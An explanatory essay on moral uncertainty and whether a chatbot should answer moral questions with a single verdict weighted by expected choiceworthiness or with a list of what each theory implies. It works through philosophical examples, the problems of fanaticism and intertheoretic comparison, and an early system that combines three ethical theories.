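# One overall verdict or a list of theories: how an AI should answer moral questions

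## The two kinds of answer and the ideas behind them

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory or claim is correct, even when one knows the facts. It matters for artificial intelligence because people ask chatbots moral questions, and the leading theories conflict on many of them. A chatbot can combine the theories into one overall verdict, weighting each theory by its probability. Or it can give a per-theory list, which states what each theory implies, with or without the theory's probability. AI companies give their models instructions that are relevant to this choice, but most of the arguments come from moral philosophy.

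The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* traces the philosophical problem to a seventeenth-century dispute among Catholic theologians. Jansenists held that a person must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the problem in the late twentieth century, often with abortion in mind, but have given it sustained attention only since Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000.

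People who ask a chatbot a moral question mostly want a judgment. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) sorted about 68,000 prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and ThoughtTrace, by the role the user gave the AI. For questions of right and wrong, they distinguish an "Evaluator", which makes the judgment, from a "Deliberator", which explains the considerations and perspectives without deciding between them. This is close to the difference between an overall verdict and a per-theory list. In both collections, more than 90 per cent of prompts aimed at the user's beliefs asked for a ready-made judgment or interpretation. This group includes questions about what other people meant or felt as well as moral judgments. Prompts about choosing an action split more evenly, with about 45 per cent asking the AI to decide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which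 examines real conversations with a language model, describes some users who repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing and then adopted the model's commitments as their own standards.

### The lottery winner

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing by giving much of the money away. The winner could give to Malaria Consortium, which Makins picks for its reputation as the most effective charity available, or to a few close relatives, who would gain financial security. The winner takes two moral theories seriously. On an impartial welfare theory, the best gift is the one that most promotes wellbeing and relieves suffering, whoever benefits. On a theory of special duties to family, benefits to close relatives count for more. Makins assigns these scores to the choice, and the last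 column is the difference between them.

| Theory | Credence | Malaria charity | Family | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial welfare | 0.4 | 1000 | 10 | 990 |
| Special duties to family | 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

A *moral theory* here is a view that ranks a person's options by how strong the moral reasons for them are. Utilitarianism is a complete moral theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) also counts partial theories and single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. As stated in the table, the winner's two theories are also partial, because they rank two gifts but don't cover lying or promise-keeping.

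*Credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. The winner thinks the family theory is somewhat more likely to be correct, with a credence of 0.6. Few people could put such an exact number on a moral conviction, but MacAskill and colleagues think their arguments work equally well with imprecise credences.

The word has a second use in AI research. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on building moral theories into AI systems, treats a moral credence as a proxy for the proportion of people in a group who favour a theory. On that reading, 0.6 would mean that six people in ten side with the family. A survey could establish that, but it would not show that the six are probably right. If a chatbot tells the winner "60 per cent" without explanation, the winner cannot tell which meaning is intended or whose credence it is. In Makins's example the credences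 belong to the winner. An AI could ask for them or supply its own, and advice based on the AI's credences is different in kind from advice that works out what follows from the winner's.

*Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for an option, according to one moral theory. The entries of 1000, 10, 40 and 60 are choiceworthiness scores. Some theories only rank options from most to least choiceworthy, without scores, and Makins points out that the Ten Commandments do not even provide a ranking.

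*Stakes* are the size of the difference between the options according to one theory. If the welfare theory is correct, a gift to the family wastes nearly all the good the money could have done. If the family theory is correct, a gift to the charity is a modest mistake. Makins compares the role of stakes in moral choice to wearing a seatbelt. Most drivers think a crash on any given trip is unlikely, but they buckle up because a crash would be so much worse than the inconvenience. The table needs a caveat, however, because treating 990 as larger than 20 is a comparison across theories. It assumes that a point of choiceworthiness on the welfare theory is worth the same as a point on the family theory, and many philosophers, including Makins, doubt that anything in the theories themselves could make this true.

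All of this uncertainty is moral. The winner might also have factual doubts that evidence could settle, such as whether the charity's programmes reach the children who need them or whether the relatives would spend the money well. MacAskill and colleagues isolate moral uncertainty with the example of Alice, who has £20 and can either eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all of this but does not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

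Both kinds of doubt affect the same table, but in different places. Learning that the charity's programme had failed would lower the score of 1000 and leave the credence of 0.4 unchanged. The credence would rise, with no change to the scores, in response to an argument that strangers matter as much as relatives. So an AI that looks up the latest evaluation of the charity, however thoroughly it searches, helps only with the scores.

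The winner could escape the difficulty by becoming certain of one theory. MacAskill and colleagues give several reasons why this would usually be a mistake. Ethics is hard because it requires people to balance many arguments and intuitions at once, and a mistake about one of them can change the conclusion. Equally intelligent and well-read people who have thought about the same moral questions disagree. People are also overconfident in general. In studies of judgment, subjects who said they were 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Those studies used questions with checkable answers. Nobody can score moral beliefs that way, so we can only infer that people are overconfident about ethics too, but the inference is reasonable given how widely the pattern holds elsewhere.

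### Two answers to the winner

Suppose the winner describes the choice to a chatbot and asks where the money should go. An answer that gives an overall verdict might run:

> Give the money to the malaria charity. I have weighed the main moral views that bear on your choice, and taken together they favour the charity.

An answer in the form of a per-theory list might run:

> Two moral views bear on your choice. One is that you should do the most good you can, no matter who benefits, which means giving to the malaria charity. The other is that you have special duties to your relatives, which means giving to your family. I think the impartial view is 40 per cent likely to be right and the family view 60 per cent.

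Both answers use the same table. The verdict for the charity comes from multiplying each score by the credence in its theory and adding the results, which gives the charity 424 and the family 40. Makins uses the example to illustrate this rule, then argues that it needs amending. The list involves no calculation, and every sentence in it is accurate.

A lottery winner who reads the list quickly will probably come away thinking of the family, because the list gives the family 60 per cent and the charity 40, and nothing else in the answer bears on the decision. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports eight studies of a habit of mind that would push readers this way. Participants learned about two hypotheses, one more plausible than the other. They acknowledged that the less plausible one had some chance of being true, but ignored it when making predictions, even when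 the experimenters gave them explicit probabilities. These were predictions, not moral choices, so applying the finding to the lottery winner is conjecture. But the list also presents two hypotheses with one ahead, and a reader who rounds 0.6 up to certainty will give the money to the family without noticing that any weighing took place.

So the format can change what the winner does even when the theories, credences and scores stay the same. Adding one sentence to the list closes this gap: "On the impartial view the choice matters enormously, and on the family view your family comes out only slightly ahead." This gives the winner a reason to hesitate, but the winner still has to decide how much a large difference on a less probable theory should count.

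A list can also leave out the option that a careful person would choose. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers completely, with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the drug, both survive at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. If it counts for nothing, treating Anne is best, with a score of 50 against 49 for splitting. If it counts fully, treating Charlotte is best, with a score of 100 against 98 for splitting.

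A list of what each theory recommends would include giving the drug to Anne, at 50 per cent, and giving it to Charlotte, at 50 per cent. It would leave out splitting the drug, which is not the best option on either view. Yet splitting falls short of the best option by only a point or two whichever view is correct, while each alternative risks losing about half of what is at stake or more. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be morally reckless for Susan not to split the drug. A list would have to score every option on every theory to show her this, which would make the answer much longer than most people expect from a chatbot.

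### What an answer can show or hide

An AI's answer to a question like the winner's can show or hide four things: what each theory implies, how much credence the AI gives each theory, how much is at stake according to each theory, and the rule that combines them. The specimen answers differ on the first two and don't mention the stakes.

| | Specimen overall verdict | Specimen per-theory list |
|---|---|---|
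| What each theory implies | Hidden | Shown |
| Credence in each theory | Hidden | Shown |
| Stakes on each theory | Hidden | Hidden |
| Rule that combines the theories | Hidden | No rule applied; the reader has to supply one |

Both formats can include more detail than this. An answer can recommend the charity and then show everything in the winner's table, along with the calculation, so the winner can see that the recommendation depends on the 990. A list can also give the stakes. When both formats are as complete as possible, they differ only in whether the AI applies a combining rule or leaves that to the person asking.

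The rule is probably the easiest of the four to overlook, and it decides the outcome in the winner's case. With the same table, a rule that follows the theory with the highest credence would send the money to the family. A winner who hears only "give to the charity" can't know that the AI chose between such rules, and so can't object to the choice. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning in language models, gives credit to responses that assign weights or priorities to the moral considerations in a case and justify how they interact. In some cases, its criteria also allow a model advising a human to end by explaining the trade-offs between valid options without choosing one. A list that explained to the winner how someone might weigh a probable theory with low stakes against a less probable one with high stakes could meet both criteria.

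Whether an AI should also give an overall verdict depends partly on whether a defensible one exists. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as externalism, argue that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's beliefs about the facts, not on their credences in moral theories. On their view, the winner's 0.4 and 0.6 don't affect where the money should go. Most participants in the debate think the credences do matter, but they disagree about how to use them, and the rules they propose give conflicting advice.

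Whatever the philosophers conclude, either format could leave the person asking better able to judge. A winner who receives a sound verdict may learn nothing about why it is sound, while one who receives a list may misread it and give to the family. The authority that people grant to the adviser also matters. *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* (DeSteno, 2026), an opinion piece for the Washington Post, reports studies in which participants who were more religious were more likely to see chatbots as having moral authority, and sought moral guidance from them more often. Someone who sees a chatbot that way may stop thinking about the question once told "give to the charity", when a list would have kept them thinking.

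The popularity of verdicts doesn't show that they serve people well, either. Cheng and colleagues also analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 American users of ChatGPT and Claude donated from their chat histories. In a growing share of their personal questions, these users asked the AI to supply the judgment, the decision or the words. Many were surprised and unhappy when the researchers showed them this pattern, and said they meant to ask for less of this in future.

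## The case for one verdict by expected choiceworthiness

A chatbot that gives the lottery winner an overall verdict needs a rule for reaching one. The rule that philosophers usually treat as the default is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This is the rule behind the specimen verdict for the charity. As a formula:

Expected choiceworthiness of A = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + …

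Here C₁ is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. For the winner, the sums are:

- Charity: 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 40 = 400 + 24 = 424
- Family: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 4 + 36 = 40

The charity wins by 384 points, because the stakes are 990 on the welfare theory and only 20 on the more probable family theory.

The credences could change a great deal without changing the verdict. If p is the credence in the impartial theory, giving to the charity scores higher whenever p × 990 is greater than (1 − p) × 20, or when p is above 20/1010, about 2 per cent. A winner who was 97 per cent sure that family comes first should still give to the charity, by 68.8 points to 58.5. The scores could also change somewhat. With credences of 0.4 in the impartial theory and 0.6 in the other, the charity stays ahead as long as the gap between the two options' scores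 on the impartial theory is above 30. This all assumes that the two theories share a unit of value, which is a separate difficulty.

### Why stakes should count

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, observed that few people had argued for the default rule, and set out to do so. In one of their examples, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto for dinner, and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value. If it has none, the meals are morally equal, but if it has some, the risotto is better. By ordering the foie gras she would risk doing wrong and gain nothing, so it seems her doubts should affect what she orders.

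Jane loses nothing by being careful, but the stakes become important when being careful means giving something up. MacAskill and Ord imagine someone deciding whether to harm many people seriously in order to spare another group a slightly greater harm. This person has 51 per cent credence that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, which would make going ahead slightly better, and 49 per cent credence that doing harm is much worse, which would make going ahead a grave wrong. It would be reckless to go ahead just because the first view is two percentage points more likely to be true.

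MacAskill and Ord's main argument is that we already weigh probabilities and stakes together when we are unsure about facts, and they see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of an asteroid with a 1-in-1000 chance of wiping out humanity and a million-dollar device that could deflect it. We should obviously build the device, even though we would almost certainly be wasting the money. We can also give a moral theory a 40 per cent probability even if basic moral truths are necessary truths, and so not a matter of chance like a coin toss. The digits of π are necessary too, yet a person who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is a 7.

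People can't always tell whether their doubt is factual or moral. In another of the paper's examples, Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to go to great expense to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat. This example is a problem for critics of the analogy, because many real moral questions also mix the two.

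MacAskill and Ord would replace expected value with a more risk-averse rule for moral uncertainty if that rule turned out to be correct for factual uncertainty. The winner's verdict would stay the same, because the charity's worst score, 40, is higher than the family's worst score, 10.

They also argue that rules which ignore stakes go wrong in other ways. My Favourite Theory, which would send the winner's money to the family, can give different advice depending on how finely a person divides up the theories. A natural repair is to choose the option that is most likely to be right, adding together the credences of all the theories that favour it. MacAskill and Ord call this My Favourite Option, and they show that it can lead someone through a series of choices to a worse position. Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories:

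| Theory | Credence | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.33 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Theory 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Theory 3 | 0.34 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Ursula starts with A and can swap it for B. Two of the three theories favour B, so she swaps. Two favour C over B, so she swaps again, and two favour A′ over C, so she swaps a third time. She now has A′, which is worse than A on every theory. If she had compared expected choiceworthiness, she would have kept A, which scores 3.00 against 2.68 for B, 2.32 for C and 2.00 for A′.

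### From a rule to an answer

The winner can't work out what to do from a list of verdicts and credences alone. If the welfare theory gave the charity a score of 30 instead of 1000, and the rest of the table stayed the same, the charity's overall score would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 36, below the family's 40. The list would still show the charity at 40 per cent and the family at 60, even though the recommended gift would have changed from the charity to the family.

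Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects the rule, but one of her examples supports this point. Betsy can press a red button without knowing what it does. An adviser with sound moral views reports being 90 per cent sure that pressing it is required, though failing to press it wouldn't be a grave wrong, and 10 per cent sure that pressing it is gravely wrong. Harman thinks Betsy should leave the button alone. If the adviser hadn't mentioned how serious each wrong would be, Betsy would have heard only that the odds were nine to one in favour of pressing.

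A list can include the stakes, so the remaining argument for a verdict is practical. An AI can do the calculation easily, while people weighing two possibilities in their heads tend to ignore the less likely one, as Johnson and colleagues found when they studied predictions. A verdict can also show how much depends on the credences: "Give to the charity, unless you are more than 98 per cent sure that your family should come first." The winner can use that advice without deciding whether the right figure is 60 or 75 per cent.

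### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

That 98 per cent may also be alarming, because if a 3 per cent credence can overrule a 97 per cent one, much smaller credences might do the same. The formula sets no limit on how small they can be. Suppose the winner gives one chance in a thousand to a theory on which neglecting one's relatives is a monstrous wrong. If that theory put the family ahead by more than about 384,000 points, it would reverse the verdict. This problem is called fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes controls the overall verdict.

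Infinite stakes make the problem worse. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, under which lying is better by 9.9 points, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If a lie scores minus infinity on the absolutist theory, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and Doug should let ten people die. The result would be the same if his credence in absolutism were one in a billion.

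The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting the conclusion or giving absolutism zero or infinitely small credence. MacAskill and Ord reject both options. Accepting the conclusion would not work because in real life Doug should also have some credence in theories on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and in others on which either choice is infinitely right. A sum that includes both plus and minus infinity is undefined, so Doug could not use the rule to choose. Zero credence in absolutism would mean being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind, and even an infinitely small credence looks overconfident, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe held the view on some readings.

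MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that factual uncertainty has the same problem. Everyone should give some chance to the possibility that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and decision theorists have no fully satisfactory way to handle that possibility. Whatever solves the problem for facts should solve it for morality. This is a fair defence of the analogy, but it is less help to a chatbot that has to answer Doug today. They also point out that the standard remedy, an upper and lower limit on choiceworthiness, has severe problems. It makes decisions depend oddly on facts about the past and leads to bizarre advice for anyone close to the limit.

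MacAskill and Ord also suggest two ways to rewrite Doug's table. The first treats absolutism as a bare ranking, which puts lying below not lying with no claim about how much worse it is. A voting method could then combine absolutism with utilitarianism, and Doug should lie. The second keeps the infinity but assumes that the two theories agree about the badness of a lie, instead of the value of a life as in the original table. On utilitarianism, the lie has a value of −0.1 and the ten lives have a value of 10, so the net benefit of lying is 99 times the badness of the lie. On absolutism, the loss is one lie, and the lives matter only as a tie-breaker. MacAskill and Ord find this comparison less natural than the original one, but Doug can't rule it out. He should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

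These suggestions help much less when the stakes are finite. The theory that puts the family 384,000 points ahead uses ordinary numbers, so the formula has to include them. An AI could ignore theories with credences below some cut-off, but that would be a different rule, and someone would have to choose the cut-off. When MacAskill and colleagues apply the original rule to practical questions, they assume that no such theory is among those being considered.

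### Theories without numbers

Many moral views don't come with scores. Suppose the winner's family theory ranked the gift to the family above the gift to the charity but didn't score them. Scores of 60 and 40 would represent that ranking, but so would 1060 and 40. The charity wins with the first pair, as before, but the family wins by 640 to 424 with the second. The ranking gives no reason to choose one pair over the other, so giving to the family has no definite expected choiceworthiness.

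MacAskill and Ord accept this, and defend the rule only for theories that provide amounts people can compare. They think more theories do so than it might seem. Many duty-based theories forbid killing but make an exception when enough lives depend on it. If the exception begins at ten thousand lives, it seems natural to treat the wrong of killing one person as being as large as the good of saving ten thousand. A chatbot could similarly ask the winner how much more good the charity would have to do before it became right to give the money to strangers. If the winner can answer, their theory has at least rough numbers in it.

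Someone who says that no amount of good would be enough to justify an act has given a command, which the formula can't use. MacAskill and colleagues switch to a voting method for theories like this. They generally fit the rule to the information each theory provides, so an AI following them would need several rules and a way to tell which one applied.

Some theories don't rank all the options. MacAskill and colleagues consider a person who has 99.99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent in a theory on which nobody can compare one person's wellbeing with another's. On that second theory, saving a hundred lives is neither better nor worse than curing a different person's headache. One could extend the formula by filling in the missing comparisons in every consistent way and recommending an option only if it wins in every resulting version. But in some versions the headache matters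 a trillion times as much as the lives, so a credence of one in ten thousand would be enough to stop the formula from recommending the obvious choice, saving the lives. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the scores so that each version has the same spread as utilitarianism. Saving the lives then wins, but only because of a convention about spread that isn't part of either theory.

### Whether moral doubt should count at all

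The objections so far concern how to calculate a verdict, but Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that there is one to calculate. In one of his examples, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains syrup but might contain arsenic. In another, Martha has studied the arguments about meat and is fairly sure, correctly in this example, that eating steak is permissible. Carla would do wrong to use the bottle. Weatherson thinks Martha can eat the steak, because a mere probability that eating meat is wrong shouldn't change what she does, though he grants that this view isn't particularly intuitive. His deeper objection is that a person who avoided steak only to reduce the risk of wrongdoing would care about being in the right rather than about cows, a motive some philosophers call moral fetishism.

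Harman's main argument is that we can blame people for acting on a terrible moral view, even if they are certain of it. If people should act on their moral credences, then such a person should act on that view, and nobody could blame them for doing so. She also describes Bob, who has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter Sue. After listening to a conservative speaker, Bob has 10 per cent credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong is grave enough, the formula favours breaking the promise. Harman thinks Bob should teach Sue, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he refused.

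Bob's case is a problem for any AI that accepts whatever credences a user supplies, because it would base its calculation on Bob's prejudice and give him the result as advice. Sepielli replies that only well-grounded credences matter, and that a Nazi's confidence in his moral view doesn't excuse what he does. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, a direct answer to Harman, Sepielli argues that this avoids the conclusions she objects to. Bob's 10 per cent would then count only if the speaker had given him good reason for it. The reply seems right, but it makes the AI's job harder, because the AI would have to judge which moral credences are reasonable before it calculated anything.

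MacAskill and colleagues answer the general objection by separating what is right from what it is sensible to do when one can't tell what is right. Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both of her theories, but it is still the sensible choice. They reply to the fetishism objection that a good person cares about animals and also about whether she is acting wrongly. Someone who didn't care whether she was acting wrongly would have no reason to change her behavior when she discovered she had been mistaken.

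They extend Susan's case by supposing that she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought hard about the moral status of chimpanzees. Buying the letter seems wise. But whichever theory is true, buying the letter and then doing the right thing is slightly worse than doing the right thing straight away. If Susan should do whatever is in fact right, it is hard to explain why she should buy the letter. The lottery winner who takes the time to consult a chatbot is in a similar position.

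Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, gives the critics another argument. Unlike some ordinary facts, moral facts are accessible in principle, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. But this doesn't help a winner who has to decide this month.

If the critics are right, their objection applies to the per-theory list too. Credences in moral theories would have no bearing on where the money should go, so there would be little point in reporting them. Harman does allow that such credences can matter as evidence about ordinary facts. Betsy's adviser has sound moral views, so the adviser's warning suggests that the button might do something terrible. But the winner already knows the relevant facts about both gifts and would learn no new ones from a chatbot's percentages. On this view, an AI would help most by arguing about what people owe to relatives and to strangers.

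### Quick conclusions about meat and abortion

If the rule is sound, it can look like a shortcut through some of the hardest disputes in ethics. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), a post on an Oxford University blog, argues that killing animals for food, if wrong at all, is about as wrong as murder, and that it has no comparable moral benefit. The post concludes that even someone who thinks such killing is probably permissible shouldn't do it. Its next example is abortion.

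MacAskill and colleagues warn that arguments like this are too quick, because credences on one question interact with credences on others. Buying beef causes farmers to raise more cattle, some of which have fairly good lives. On a view that counts every additional good life as a benefit, it might be wrong not to buy the beef. A restricted diet can also cost more. An extra $1.53 a week for forty years comes to about $3,200, which they estimate could do as much good as saving a life in a poor country. Someone who takes that seriously could instead eat whatever is cheapest and donate the difference. The case against factory-farmed chicken remains fairly strong despite these complications, because few people think that those birds have lives worth living.

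Abortion is similar. A person who gives some credence to the view that a fetus has a right to life should also give some to views on which having a child is wrong, perhaps because of its effect on the environment. Pregnancy and adoption also take time and money that could help other people. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that moral doubt alone can't prove vegetarians or opponents of abortion right, not that either group is mistaken. They also conclude that applying the rule may create more work for ethicists.

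MacAskill and Ord do some of that work for a question close to the winner's, whether people in rich countries have to give money to fight extreme poverty. They put the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life at about $3,400. It would clearly be wrong to let a child drown to save that amount, and they think it would still be wrong if the child had only a one-in-ten chance of drowning. So if there is a duty to give, ignoring it is at least ten times as serious as giving when there is no duty, and a credence of 10 per cent is enough to make giving the right choice. At a one-in-a-hundred chance, the intuition becomes shaky, and they suggest that a person with less than 1 per cent credence in the duty could keep the money. Between 1 and 10 per cent, the answer depends on judgments that don't come from the formula.

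The winner's table is also too simple. For example, it leaves out the view that benefits to badly off people count for more, which would probably increase the charity's lead. A chatbot that used the rule responsibly would have to look for such considerations before giving a verdict, and some of them would favour the other side.

### An early implementation

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) built a system that used a version of this rule to combine three ethical theories. They knew of no earlier attempt to build and test such a system. They trained one model each for utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, using parts of ETHICS, a public collection of moral examples. All three models started from DeBERTa-v3, a language model far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. Each model scored the actions under consideration, and the system combined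 the scores.

The system gave the three theories equal weight because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for them, at 32, 31 and 37 per cent. This treats a credence as a share of opinion, as *Accounting for Context* did again in 2026. The system also departed from the plain formula by dividing each theory's scores for the options by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. When there are only two options, this makes the gap between them the same size on every theory. With the lottery winner's scores and credences, the charity's advantage would shrink to 0.8 and the family's would be 1.2, so the money would go to the family. The adjustment removes the sensitivity to stakes that MacAskill and Ord had argued for.

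Takeshita and colleagues tested the system on short descriptions of everyday behaviour that ordinary people had labelled as right or wrong. The combined system agreed with the labels 82.3 per cent of the time, compared with 77.1 per cent for the virtue model, 76.5 per cent for the utilitarian model and 71.5 per cent for the duty model. The improvement is weak evidence for the philosophical rule, because averaging several imperfect predictors often improves accuracy, and the test measured agreement with common opinion. The test also left out dilemmas and politically divisive questions, where the theories are most likely to conflict. In addition, the people who wrote the utilitarian training examples had considered only the wellbeing of the person described, while a utilitarian would count everyone affected.

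Three doctoral students in philosophy then compared the system with Delphi, an earlier model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. The students agreed with the combined system on 14 of 16 pairs of actions and with Delphi on 13. Two of them preferred Delphi's format, which gives one answer to one question, over a ranking of options. One student thought the combined system would help people without training in ethics because it drew on several positions. The other two thought neither system would help such people, and all three thought neither would help an expert, because neither gave reasons. Takeshita and colleagues had expected the separate outputs of the three theories to serve as a kind of explanation. After hearing from the students, they proposed that each model should also state why its theory favours one action over another.

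## Whether value can be compared across theories

The charity's lead of 424 points to 40 depends on a one-to-one exchange rate between the two theories' points. Takeshita and colleagues in effect used a different rate when they rescaled the scores, so their method would favour the family. Anyone who calculates an overall verdict from expected choiceworthiness needs such a rate. Philosophers disagree about where it could come from, and some think none exists.

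### What a theory's numbers mean

Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and boils at 100, or 32 and 212 in Fahrenheit. The two scales have different zero points and degree sizes, but they measure the same temperatures. If the gap between a cool day and a hot one is twice the gap between a cool day and a mild one in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Both are interval scales, which means that only the order of the items and the ratios of the gaps between them carry information.

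MacAskill and colleagues treat the scores of many moral theories in the same way. If the numbers CW represent a theory on an interval scale, so do the numbers CW′, where

CW′ = k × CW + c

Here k is any positive number, which stretches or shrinks the scale, and c is any number, which shifts it up or down.

Ratios of gaps need at least three options, so suppose the lottery winner could also burn the money, which scores 0 on both theories. On the impartial theory, the three scores are 1000 for the charity, 10 for the family and 0 for burning, so a gift to the family is one hundredth of the way from burning the money to giving it to the charity. Without using scores, we can say that a certain gift to the family is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of the gift to the charity and a 99 per cent chance of burning the money. Dividing these scores by 50 gives 20, 0.2 and 0, which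 changes the overall verdict. But the theory stays the same, because the gift to the family is still one hundredth of the way up and still exactly as good as the same gamble.

| Scores on the impartial theory | Charity's total | Family's total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 and 10 | 424 | 40 | Charity |
| 1500 and 510 (500 added to each) | 624 | 240 | Charity |
| 20 and 0.2 (each divided by 50) | 32 | 36.08 | Family |

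Shifting the scores doesn't change the verdict, because it adds the same amount to both totals, but shrinking them can reverse it. If someone multiplies the impartial scores by k, that theory contributes 0.4 × 990 × k, or 396k points, in favour of the charity. The family theory contributes 0.6 × 20, or 12 points, in favour of the family. The two are equal when 396k = 12, so the verdict changes to favour the family once the impartial scores shrink by a factor of more than 33.

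The charity wins if the stakes on the impartial theory are more than 1.5 times the stakes on the family theory. In the winner's table they are 49.5 times as large, but this wide margin comes from the numbers chosen for the example. Using 20 and 0.2 instead would have described the impartial theory just as accurately.

### Why the theories supply no exchange rate

Makins separates two difficulties. One, which he calls the Reference Problem, is that "choiceworthiness" may mean different things in different theories. Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither theory includes a rate for trading happiness against virtue, because each gives one of them no value. Averaging the two theories' scores would therefore be like averaging 9 inches with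 14 degrees Celsius.

The Scale Problem remains even when the theories measure the same kind of value. Makins describes someone who is certain of prioritarianism, the view that health benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but unsure how much more they matter. All the versions this person considers measure the same kind of value. Yet compared with a flatter version, one with a steeper weighting might count benefits to the badly off for more, or it might count benefits to the well off for less. Both descriptions fit the same ranking of options and gambles, but they imply different exchange rates between the two versions.

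The standard hard case compares two theories that seem closely related. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by wellbeing per person. MacAskill and colleagues note that John Broome used this pair in *Climate Matters* (2012), where he asserted that comparisons between theories are almost always impossible. The obvious exchange rate between the theories sets one unit of average wellbeing equal to one unit of total wellbeing. Brian Hedden tested this rate on a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the total rises from 6 billion to 12 billion, while the average falls by half a unit. At this rate, anyone whose credence in total utilitarianism is above about one in 12 billion should support the policy.

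Other exchange rates run into the same problem at different population sizes. If one unit of average wellbeing were worth 12 billion units of total wellbeing, the two theories would balance in Hedden's case for someone who finds them equally likely. But if the population rose to only 13 billion, with the same fall in the average, average utilitarianism would outweigh total utilitarianism by 12 to 1. If it rose to 240 billion, total utilitarianism would outweigh average utilitarianism by 19 to 1. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) calls the obvious rate implausible for this reason, and thinks any other rate would be arbitrary and even less plausible.

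MacAskill and colleagues reply that a lopsided result doesn't refute a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had ruled this out, it would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead, but that was no reason to think the planet's destruction would be less bad. The reply seems right, but it only defends a rate that someone already has grounds for, and gives us no grounds for choosing one.

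Their better evidence against the sceptics is that people compare moral views all the time. Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong, while Jane considers it an abomination. These comparisons make sense, and they seem to be about how wrong the act is on each view. A sceptic could reply that they are only about the act's rank, so that James puts extramarital sex just below jaywalking and Jane puts it near murder. But people also find it sensible to avoid factory-farmed chicken because eating it might be very wrong, even if it probably isn't. Rankings can't explain that judgment, because it depends on how wrong eating the chicken might be.

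### Comparisons from shared content

Theories are easiest to compare when they differ on only one point. Suppose two utilitarian theories agree about human welfare, but the second also counts animals, at half the weight of humans. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a world with 100 humans scores 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves the first score at 100 and raises the second to 500. It seems natural to give the humans the same value in both theories, but rules that force the theories to have equal stakes can't do this.

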